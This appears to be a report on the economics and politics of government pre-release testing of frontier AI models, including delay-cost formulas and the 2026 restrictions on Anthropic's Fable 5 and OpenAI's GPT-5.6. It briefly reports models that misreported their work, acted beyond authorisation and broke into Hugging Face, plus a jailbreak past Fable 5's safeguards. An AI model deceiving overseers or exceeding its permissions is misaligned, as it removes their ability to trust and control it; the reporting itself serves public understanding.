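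It is much harder to show that testing produced a sale. OpenAI's 2025 post lists "increasing adoption of AI" among the results of its work with the two institutes, but neither that post nor Anthropic's names a customer or contract that the testing helped win. Even a large new contract would be weak evidence, because the tested firms make some of the most capable models and a buyer could choose them for that reason alone.

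The test record has also become less convincing in one respect, because buyers now rely more on the developer's account of the results. In late 2024, the US and British institutes published their own joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. For CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5, buyers have only a few paragraphs in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI publishes some unflattering results, including the six-hour British jailbreak, but a sceptical buyer would still prefer to hear from the tester. The published terms of the CAISI agreements also don't mention a pass mark or certificate that a salesperson could show.

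Federal agencies are the buyers most likely to care about CAISI's opinion. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, to support procurement-stage evaluation for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models. A developer whose model CAISI already knows might get through such an evaluation faster. But procurement evaluation is separate from pre-release testing, and a firm could in principle go through it without having agreed to let the government test its model before release.

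The government's published tests of foreign models may help American sellers more directly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot soon after its July release. According to UK AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. That could persuade a security company to choose an American model, though a customer mainly worried about misuse might prefer the less capable one. In both cases, the result doesn't help American developers such as OpenAI and Google compete with each other.

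### What a developer exposes

Unlike a private tester hired by a developer, a government tester also works for the government. UK AISI says its safeguard testing is meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers improve their security. Information that helps a developer fix a product can also lead officials to restrict it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company previewed the model's abilities to the government before limiting the launch at the government's request.

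Thorough testing also requires more than access to a model. Anthropic gave the government testers details of its safeguard design, documented vulnerabilities and content rules, along with direct access to its classifiers' scores. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased safeguard prototypes and internal guidance on biological misuse. A criminal could use the documented vulnerabilities to plan an attack. A rival would probably care more about the safeguard designs, which could save it engineering work, and early test scores showing how strong the next product would be.

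More people might see this material as more bodies take part. CAISI's mandate includes coordinating evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Its private partners may have commercial ties. In 2025, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI, CAISI's partner on the chemistry test. Scale can run that test on models already on sale, so the stake isn't evidence that Meta learns about unreleased ones. But OpenAI or Google would still have good reason to ask what Scale can see.

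Outsiders know the safeguards in the June order and the August framework only in outline, and they know less about CAISI's own agreements. *US to evaluate upcoming models* noted that the administration had also not disclosed any controls it might impose on models because of test results.

General federal law gives some protection to confidential information that developers share with the government. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information from people who request it. The Trade Secrets Act mainly covers people serving in government, so a developer would probably have to rely on a nondisclosure agreement or ordinary trade secret law against a former official or a contractor's employee.

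Those rules are hard to apply to what people remember. Few people can do this work, and some, like Collin Burns, who was briefly CAISI's director, have worked for the developers. Nothing in the reports about Burns suggests a leak. But a tester who spent months attacking one company's safeguards and then joined a competitor would know which designs had failed, even without taking any documents. Knowledge of how a company builds its safeguards may also stay useful longer than knowledge of a particular model, which becomes outdated within months.

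In two British cases, information from or about testing became public. After the July 2026 test in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted without authorisation online, news reports attributed most of the incidents to Anthropic's model, and OpenAI's sales staff could use that comparison. According to Ticong, people familiar with Anthropic's refusal to submit Mythos 5.1 told the *Financial Times* in September that the refusal had caused concern inside the British government. A developer that never takes part gives officials fewer test results to publish or leak, though its absence may also become news, as Meta's did in June.

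### After three rivals joined

For about 20 months, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers with announced CAISI agreements. They kept their access when the other three joined, and *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the older partnerships as "ongoing". But an agreement no longer set the two apart from their main rivals.

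OpenAI and Anthropic may still benefit from their longer history with the testers. Both wrote in 2025 that continuing work finds more than a single evaluation, and Anthropic added that outside teams need time to learn a system before they can find its complex faults. CAISI had worked with Claude and ChatGPT for well over a year before it announced agreements covering Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Some repairs, such as Anthropic's restructured safeguards, can also carry over to later models.

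This head start probably shrinks each time CAISI tests a rival's model. CAISI can adapt the methods it developed against ChatGPT Agent for Google's and Microsoft's agents, so OpenAI's early cooperation helped train the people who now help its competitors. Any developer, including one with no agreement, can also read about the weaknesses in the 2025 blog posts and check its own products for them.

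OpenAI and Anthropic could even end up with less testing than before. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the new agreements would help the office "scale our work", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, but testing five firms' models takes more staff than testing two. If the office could carry out 20 in-depth evaluations a year, splitting them equally among five developers instead of two would cut each developer's share from 10 to four. Unless CAISI's capacity more than doubled, the original partners would lose some of the sustained attention they had found most useful.

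## What does a delay cost, and when does a firm accept it?

A government review costs a developer little if it overlaps with work the developer would do anyway and rivals wait just as long. If customers leave during the wait, the same review could cost a firm of OpenAI's size more than $1 billion. A developer may still accept the delay because the testing is useful or because refusing looks riskier. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a finished model because of its own test results.

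### From review days to days of delay

Let *r* be the length of a review in days, and *t* the days of the developer's own testing and launch preparation that run alongside it. The effective delay, *d*, is

d = max(0, r − t)

where "max" picks the larger of the two values, so the delay can't fall below zero. A 30-day review that overlaps with 20 days of the firm's own work delays the release by 10 days. If the firm needed 35 more days anyway, the review causes no delay.

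*r* has to include any partner stage that the developer would not have chosen. This is why the delay in the earlier March 1 example was 56 days, although the government's own access lasted only 30 days.

A developer can shorten the delay by submitting a model while its own tests still have weeks to run. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for 30 days of government access, and customers to prepare for later launches. But the August framework reportedly favors models that are nearly ready to launch, which keeps *t* small and makes the delay almost as long as the review.

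An unpredictable review delays a release more, on average, than a predictable one of the same average length. Suppose a firm has 20 days of its own work left when a review begins. A review that always takes 30 days delays the release by 10. A review equally likely to take 10 days or 50 also averages 30, but it delays the release by either zero or 30 days, an average of 15. Finishing the review early doesn't speed up the release, because the firm still has its own work to complete, but each day the review runs past that work adds a day of delay. Developers therefore have reason to want a fixed deadline as well as a short review.

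### What happens to a lead

Suppose firm A would reach the market *L* days before firm B with a comparable model. After both firms' reviews, A's lead is

L − (dA − dB)

where dA and dB are the two firms' effective delays. If A starts with a 20-day lead and each firm loses 30 days, A still leads by 20. If A loses 30 days and B loses none, A arrives 10 days *after* B.

Identical reviews can still change the lead, because the formula depends on effective delays. If both reviews take 30 days but A has 20 days of its own work left and B has 30, the review delays A by 10 days and B by none. A's lead therefore falls from 20 days to 10.

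### A price for 30 days

The price of a delay has two parts. The firm waits longer for the extra revenue that the new model would bring, and it may lose some of its existing revenue to a rival. If *R* is annual revenue, *u* the share that the new model would add, and *s* the share of existing revenue lost for a year, then

cost = R × u × d/365 + R × s

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. If a new model would raise revenue by 5%, or $2.5 billion a year, a 30-day delay would cost about $205 million in revenue. If the delay also shifted 2% of existing revenue to a rival for a year, OpenAI would lose another $1 billion. Both percentages are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of how OpenAI's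 customers behave.

| Effective delay | Assumed gain from the new model | Assumed existing revenue lost for a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5% | None | $68 million |
| 30 days | 5% | None | $205 million |
| 30 days | 5% | 2% | $1.21 billion |
| 30 days | 10% | 2% | $1.41 billion |
| 30 days | 5% | 4% | $2.21 billion |

The second assumption matters far more than the first. Losing 0.4% of existing revenue for a year would cost OpenAI as much as receiving the new model's entire contribution 30 days late. A developer therefore has more reason to worry about losing existing customers' business during a delay than about the delay itself.

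The $50 billion figure is also rough. Annualized revenue usually extends a month's or a quarter's sales to a full year, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, also put the October figure at $50 billion, well below the earlier reports. At $70 billion, the same assumptions would give $288 million for the wait and $1.4 billion for the lost customers. These amounts are revenue, not profit. A firm that sells less also spends less on computing power to serve customers, so the real loss is smaller.

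Delays cost a firm more in total when it releases models often. If OpenAI released four models a year that each added 5% to its revenue and each waited 30 days, the waiting alone would cost about $820 million a year. Under these assumptions, that is an upper estimate for the waits, because the June order covers only models above the NSA's hacking threshold and many updates may fall below it.

The formula also helps explain why the industry fought over the length of the window. For a firm with 20 days of its own work remaining, the 14-day review that industry leaders had reportedly sought would cause no delay. If the firm lost no customers, the order's 30 days would delay it by 10 days and cost it $68 million, while the May draft's 90 days would delay it by 70 days and cost it $479 million. The lobbying is decent evidence that developers expected a long review to cost them money, but weaker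 evidence of how much, because a firm may also oppose a long review for fear that officials will later make it longer or compulsory.

### How close are rival releases, and how fast do customers move?

Rival releases in late 2026 came so close together that a 30-day delay could have changed their order. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, and Google followed with Neon late that month. If a review had delayed GPT-6.2 by 30 days but not delayed Neon, Google would have launched first. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, within days of Neon, though Ergo may not compete for the same customers.

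OpenAI's own releases were just as close together. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, followed it with GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. At that pace, a model delayed by 30 days may reach the public just as its successor is due. The developer might then skip the delayed model and lose most of the return on finishing it.

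A delay loses customers only if a rival offers something better during the wait and customers are willing to switch, so release dates alone don't show whether it does. The best evidence on switching comes from the weeks after GPT-6.2's launch. Forlini reported that Google's Neon was already taking market share, according to data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can use many companies' models. Some customers evidently switch within days. But OpenRouter's data probably overstate how quickly the wider market switches, because its users can change models with little effort. A bank that has built a model into its own software has to test a replacement first.

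OpenAI's total revenue moved more slowly, staying at about $50 billion between the end of September and the end of November, about 20% below the company's internal expectations. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reported that revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, and that insiders attributed the slowdown to customers not increasing their spending. OpenAI seems to have missed out on growth more than it lost existing revenue, though new customers could also have made up for those who left.

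If $50 billion was 20% below expectations, OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion. The missing $12.5 billion is five times the gain from a new model assumed in the priced example. The *Journal* attributed at least part of the shortfall to GPT-6.2's poor reception. One early tester praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer but "genuinely hated" other parts of the model and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. A disappointing model can therefore cost a developer more than a month's delay to a good one, so a delay could pay for itself if 30 more days of testing and repair would fix the model's problems.

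### When is taking part worth it?

A developer that cares only about money should accept a review if

cost of delay < benefits of testing + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

Taking part gives a firm free security testing, influence and reassurance, but these benefits are hard to value. The penalty for staying out is even less certain. According to Levi and colleagues, the order contains no penalties for staying out, but a firm that does may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner for other firms' models. A firm also has to consider the possibility of harsher measures, since the Commerce Department already used export controls against Anthropic's models in June.

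Suppose a 30-day delay would cost OpenAI $205 million and the testing is worth $50 million to it. OpenAI would then accept the delay only if the expected penalty for refusing exceeded $155 million. If officials could respond to a refusal by forcing a model that earns a fifth of OpenAI's revenue off the market for 30 days, that would cost the firm $822 million, so it should accept the review if it thinks the chance of such a response is above about 19%. Officials would only need to leave the firm unsure whether they would do this, without explicitly threatening it.

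The result changes if customers leave. With the 2% loss, accepting the review costs OpenAI $1.21 billion. A forced removal would presumably drive customers away too, and if it also caused a 2% loss for a year, the penalty would be $1.82 billion. OpenAI would then accept the review only if it thought the chance of the penalty was at least about 63%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two firms could reasonably answer the same request differently. A developer has more to lose by refusing if it has large federal contracts, and more to lose by waiting if its customers can easily switch. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it could bear a late Gemini model more easily than Anthropic could a late Claude.

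### The choice depends on what rivals do

A firm's loss of customers depends on whether its rivals also wait, though the calculation so far has treated it as fixed. Suppose two firms each have $50 billion in annual revenue and finish comparable models on the same day. Testing is worth $300 million to each, and refusing it carries an expected penalty of $200 million. Accepting delays a firm's release by 30 days and postpones $205 million of new revenue. If only one firm waits, the other takes $1 billion of its revenue. The table shows the result for one of the two firms.

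| | Rival accepts review | Rival refuses review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm accepts review | Gains $95 million | Loses $905 million |
| Firm refuses review | Gains $800 million | Loses $200 million |

The firm does better by refusing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both refuse and each loses $200 million, although each would have gained $95 million if both had accepted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Under these assumptions, neither firm would accept unless the expected penalty rose above $905 million. If customers never switched, however, both would accept.

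In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) described safety as a collective action problem, in which each developer would like all of them to be careful but can gain by being less careful than the rest. They argued that firms cooperate more readily when they trust one another to do the same, when they lose less if others don't cooperate, and when they gain less by not cooperating themselves. In the table, the last two conditions would mean a loss below $905 million and a gain below $800 million.

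*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) modelled a race in which each team chooses how much precaution to take, precaution slows the team down, and the first to finish wins everything. When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. The lead formula gives a similar result. A firm 20 days ahead of an unreviewed rival can accept a 19-day delay and still launch first, while a firm two days ahead can accept only one day. The paper also found that knowing more about rivals can increase the danger, since a team that sees a competitor close behind has reason to cut its precautions.

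In the AI market, unlike in that race, releases come every few weeks and customers can come back, so a firm that launches second in November may launch first in January. A winner-take-all model therefore probably overstates how much a firm loses from a single late release.

OpenAI has described its own position in similar terms. In April 2025 it revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Altman told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers, though agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, called for shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes shared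 safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. The argument is sound, although OpenAI also has an interest in persuading its rivals to slow down.

Yet all five developers agreed to let CAISI test their models, which one would not expect from the table. The most likely reason is that the CAISI agreements, unlike the review in the table, set no waiting period, so a developer could join without accepting a delay to any particular release and decide later whether to wait for each model.

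### Delays that OpenAI chose for itself

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned an October launch and could have announced the model at its developer conference on September 29. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

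In the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model had become less lazy but did not reliably stay within the limits users had authorised or describe its work to them accurately enough. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose what it had done. Nothing in these reports suggests that a government review found the problems or that officials asked for the delay.

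OpenAI gave up a launch that was at most about a month away and did not release its replacement, GPT-6.2, until November. The length of the delay is uncertain because OpenAI had not announced an exact date for the planned launch, but it could have been the government's 30 days or more. A leading developer was therefore willing to accept a delay on that scale while its rivals were releasing models every few weeks.

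A government delay could cost a firm more than this delay cost OpenAI. OpenAI was choosing between a late release and a faulty one, whereas a developer waiting for a review may have a sound model ready to sell. GPT-6 Astra was also already on the market, so OpenAI gave up only the improvement over that model. A firm whose current product had fallen behind would have had more to lose.

The timing may also have made the decision easier. The delay came amid a wider industry push to slow down, one day before AI executives were due to meet Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Two weeks earlier, Altman had said that a greater focus on safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American developers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Holding back a model that week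 let OpenAI show that it meant this. The safety failures are still enough to explain the decision, since a model that misreports its own actions could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits.

OpenAI had accepted an earlier delay in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It took both steps after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and after early evidence that Astra might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".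 It also estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored.

A pause in training can cost a developer more than a pause before release. A developer can keep working on its next model while a finished one waits for review, so only sales are delayed. Stopping training delays the current model and possibly the models that build on it. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August may therefore have cost more than two weeks of government testing would have, although the company published no figure for either.

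### Where the formulas fail

The revenue formula assumes that a developer could sell more by releasing a model sooner, but OpenAI couldn't in September. Siddiqui reported that demand for Astra had used so much computing power that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A firm in that position gains few customers by launching another model that needs a lot of computing power a month earlier, and a review might even give it time to add capacity. Delaying a model that needed less computing power, however, would prolong the shortage.

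The formula also leaves out investors. OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, and Forlini suggests that slowing revenue growth could be one reason. If a late model lowered the price of the new shares by 1%, existing shareholders would lose about $200 million, roughly as much as the 30-day wait costs in the priced example. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and a delay shortly before that sale could cost far more than the same delay a year later.

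The largest gap concerns what a developer does with a model before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment, meaning use by the company's own staff, as a separate stage from external deployment. While customers wait, the model may already be writing the developer's code and running its experiments. Under the lead formula, that developer would count as 30 days behind, even if it were ahead in the work that determines who has the best model next year.

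Suppose the unreleased model makes a developer's research 10% faster. During a 30-day review, its staff complete 33 days' worth of work, so the next model is ready three days sooner. The developer loses 30 days of sales but recovers three of those days on its next release. If staff can't use the model during the review, as one reading of the August framework suggests, the developer doesn't recover those three days.

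The effect grows with the speed-up. At 50%, using the model internally during a 30-day review would bring the next model forward by 15 days, and the developer might care more about keeping internal access than about shortening the review. Competition would also be closer to the winner-take-all race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described, because each model would help its owner build the next one before rivals could catch up. A rule that delayed public release but allowed internal use would then do little to slow the leading developer, while customers and smaller firms waited for the model.

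## What happened when the government held back Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026?

In June 2026 a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw its new Fable 5 model for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers for 13 days at officials' request. Each firm probably lost at most a few hundred million dollars in sales, and neither clearly gained on the other. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had the biggest gain in the usage figures. It announced a cheap open-weight model four days after Fable 5 went offline, though that model would probably have attracted users anyway.

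### From Mythos to the June 12 directive

Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos worried officials in Washington about what such models could do to computer networks. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes David Sacks, who recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks blamed Amodei for the alarm but conceded there was "some truth" in the warning.

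On June 9 Anthropic put a new model of this class on sale in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had the strongest safeguards the company had used. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release.

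Fable 5 had already gone through voluntary testing. In the weeks before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

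The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after the launch. Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written to Amodei to place both models under export controls. The controls barred access by anyone outside the United States and by foreign nationals inside it, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

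### Was there a security reason?

According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) relayed reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak, and that the White House then worried about China's access to the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and that the model identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

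Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that other products on sale didn't already offer. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but some outside evidence supports it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the directive, also tested the safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

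The government's case is stronger for the first few days than for the whole period. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as able to find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept Fable 5 from doing the same. Officials had just learned of a hole in those safeguards and could not know how large it was, so a short suspension while someone checked would have been reasonable. It is harder to see why the check took until the end of June, or why the order depended on nationality, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

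Amazon's role matters for competition because it supplies Anthropic and sells Claude models through its cloud service, but also sells its own models. The reports contain no sign that Amazon wanted to hurt Anthropic, and Amazon also lost a product in the shutdown. Still, any developer can now see that a report about a rival's model may be enough to get that model withdrawn.

Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily someone else could discover it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure, based on Anthropic's evidence. The scale does not bind government officials, but they would at least have to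 explain why if they ignored a low score.

### How the models came back

On June 26, after 14 days, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Lutnick wrote to the company that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was better protected than Mythos 5. Officials may have found it easier to approve access for a short list of American defenders than for the general public.

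The administration lifted the controls on both models on the evening of June 30, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which made Fable 5 slightly more annoying for Anthropic's programmers and business customers than it was before.

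Anthropic also made several promises to the government. For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, assign staff to help the testers, and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It also offered a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research. Anthropic announced the promises on the day the controls ended, but it didn't write that the government had made them a condition of lifting the controls. It presented them as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation.

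Fable 5 also came back with usage limits, which were probably Anthropic's commercial choice rather than a government condition. Subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 through July 7, and after that they had to pay by usage. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* shows that Anthropic had planned a similar switch from the start, including Fable 5 in subscriptions until June 22 and charging by usage from June 23. The shutdown used up most of that introductory period.

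### OpenAI's narrower launch

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Two days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Lutnick. The company instead began a preview for roughly 20 trusted partners, whose names it shared with the government but did not disclose publicly.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested the limit and argues that such a process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI accepted the limit as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Its formal complaint was milder than that of Anthropic, which had warned that the standard applied to Fable 5 would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials used it across the industry.

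Officials did not publish their reasons for the request. OpenAI judged that Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, was below its own "Critical" level of hacking ability because it found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack without help. But OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while producing about a third as much text. Mythos Preview was the model that had alarmed officials in Washington in April, so Sol's similar score probably explains much of their caution.

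The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the models to the general public on July 9. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*, confirmed that the models were available in ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and OpenAI's service for other businesses.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First release | June 9, to the public | June 26, to about 20 customers |
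| Government's method | Export control directive | Request |
| Access during the restriction | None | About 20 approved customers |
| General access returned or began | July 1 | July 9 |
| Length of restriction | 19 days | 13 days |

Anthropic fared worse than OpenAI. Its customers lost a product that some had already begun to use, whereas OpenAI's customers only had to wait for one and still had GPT-5.5. OpenAI could also publish its test scores and collect feedback during the preview. Anthropic did benefit a little from how soon the directive came. The research firm Forrester judged that the direct loss was limited because customers had had access to Fable 5 for only about 72 hours and had not built it deeply into their systems.

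The restriction on GPT-5.6 partly offset the earlier one on Fable 5. With no government action, Fable 5 would have reached the public 17 days before GPT-5.6. Instead, it returned eight days before GPT-5.6's general release, so Anthropic's lead shrank by nine days. If officials had restricted only Anthropic, GPT-5.6 would have gone on general sale five days before Fable 5 came back, and OpenAI would have had the newest American flagship to itself for those five days. Nobody has reported that officials limited GPT-5.6 to be fair to Anthropic.

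### Who gained users?

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, the model-switching service. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) counted the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) that OpenRouter's users sent to each developer's models in June.

| Developer | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 23–29 | Change from first week to last, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −1.5 |
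| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.1 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −3.2 |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −6.8 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +2.8 |

Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell by 3.1 percentage points between the week of Fable 5's launch and the end of June. About half of that drop reversed the gain from launch week, since the share ended June only 1.5 points below its level the week before the launch. The amount of text sent to Anthropic's models fell by about 5%, while OpenRouter's total traffic grew by about 10%.

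Google is a useful comparison because there were no reports of officials restricting its models in those weeks. Its share fell 3.2 points over the month, twice as much as Anthropic's, so something other than the export controls was taking traffic from American developers.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai announced on June 16, accounted for a good part of it. The model cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5, and anyone could download it. Sacks called it "just a tick below Opus 4.8". The zeros in the table somewhat exaggerate GLM's rise because they appear to leave out the older GLM-5.1, which was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. With GLM-5.1 included, GLM's share probably rose by five to six percentage points.

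*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took the share that Anthropic lost, but weekly totals can't show which users switched to which models. GLM-5.2 would have been cheap, capable and new even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale. The shutdown probably drew more attention to GLM-5.2, because newspapers covered the two stories together, and led some developers to try it that week instead of Fable 5. One analyst quoted by Reuters expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning developers would send only some of their work to the Chinese model.

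American rivals were not well placed to fill the gap. The substitutes that *Quantitative Analysis* discusses are GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6, and models from Japan's Sakana AI (a small one) and the Chinese security company 360. It mentions no new model from Google, xAI or Meta in those weeks. OpenAI's share of OpenRouter traffic did rise by 1.6 points after the launch week, before most people could use GPT-5.6. But OpenRouter traffic is weak evidence about large American companies, because OpenAI has less than 5% of it and Xiaomi has three times as much as OpenAI.

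The expense management company Ramp has data on business adoption because it can see which AI developers its customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's data in April, with 34.4% of businesses to OpenAI's 32.3%. Anthropic kept its lead after the shutdown. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported that in July Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, while OpenAI's rose by 0.23 points to 39.7%. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put Anthropic at 43.8% in August, further ahead of OpenAI. Both firms' shares are so much higher than in April that Ramp may have changed its sample or method, so the monthly changes are safer to use than the rise since spring.

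Ramp's measure counts paying customers, not how much they spend. A company that moved half its work from Claude to GPT-5.6 would count as a customer of both Anthropic and OpenAI. The figures therefore show that businesses did not abandon Anthropic, but they might not reflect a shift in spending.

Ramp's figures also show a gain for a third firm, xAI. Its share rose by 0.94 percentage points in July to 4% of businesses, its fastest growth in a year. After a model became unavailable overnight, some companies may have signed up with another supplier, as consultants were recommending at the time. But Ramp doesn't give a cause, and Fable 5 was back on sale by July.

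### What did the restrictions cost?

Neither firm has published a figure for the effect on its revenue. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reported that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the restriction on Fable 5, and then rebounded. Anthropic's annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 35% between the start of July and late August, to more than $40 billion, helped by GPT-5.6.

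The method used earlier for the 30-day delay can turn these figures into a rough estimate for each firm. Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of what businesses in Ramp's data spent on Anthropic's models in the month after its return. At July's revenue, that is $7.4 billion a year, or about $390 million over 19 days. The real loss was probably smaller, because some of that money would have gone to older Claude models anyway, Ramp's sample for this figure leans towards technology companies, and many subscribers would have paid nothing extra for Fable 5 before June 23.

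If GPT-5.6 caused the whole increase of roughly $10 billion in OpenAI's annualised revenue, releasing it 13 days late would have cost the company about $370 million. This is probably also an overestimate, because OpenAI would have grown somewhat without a new model. So the government's request may have cost OpenAI about as much in postponed sales as the export controls cost Anthropic. Neither estimate includes customers who left for good, which was a greater risk for Anthropic.

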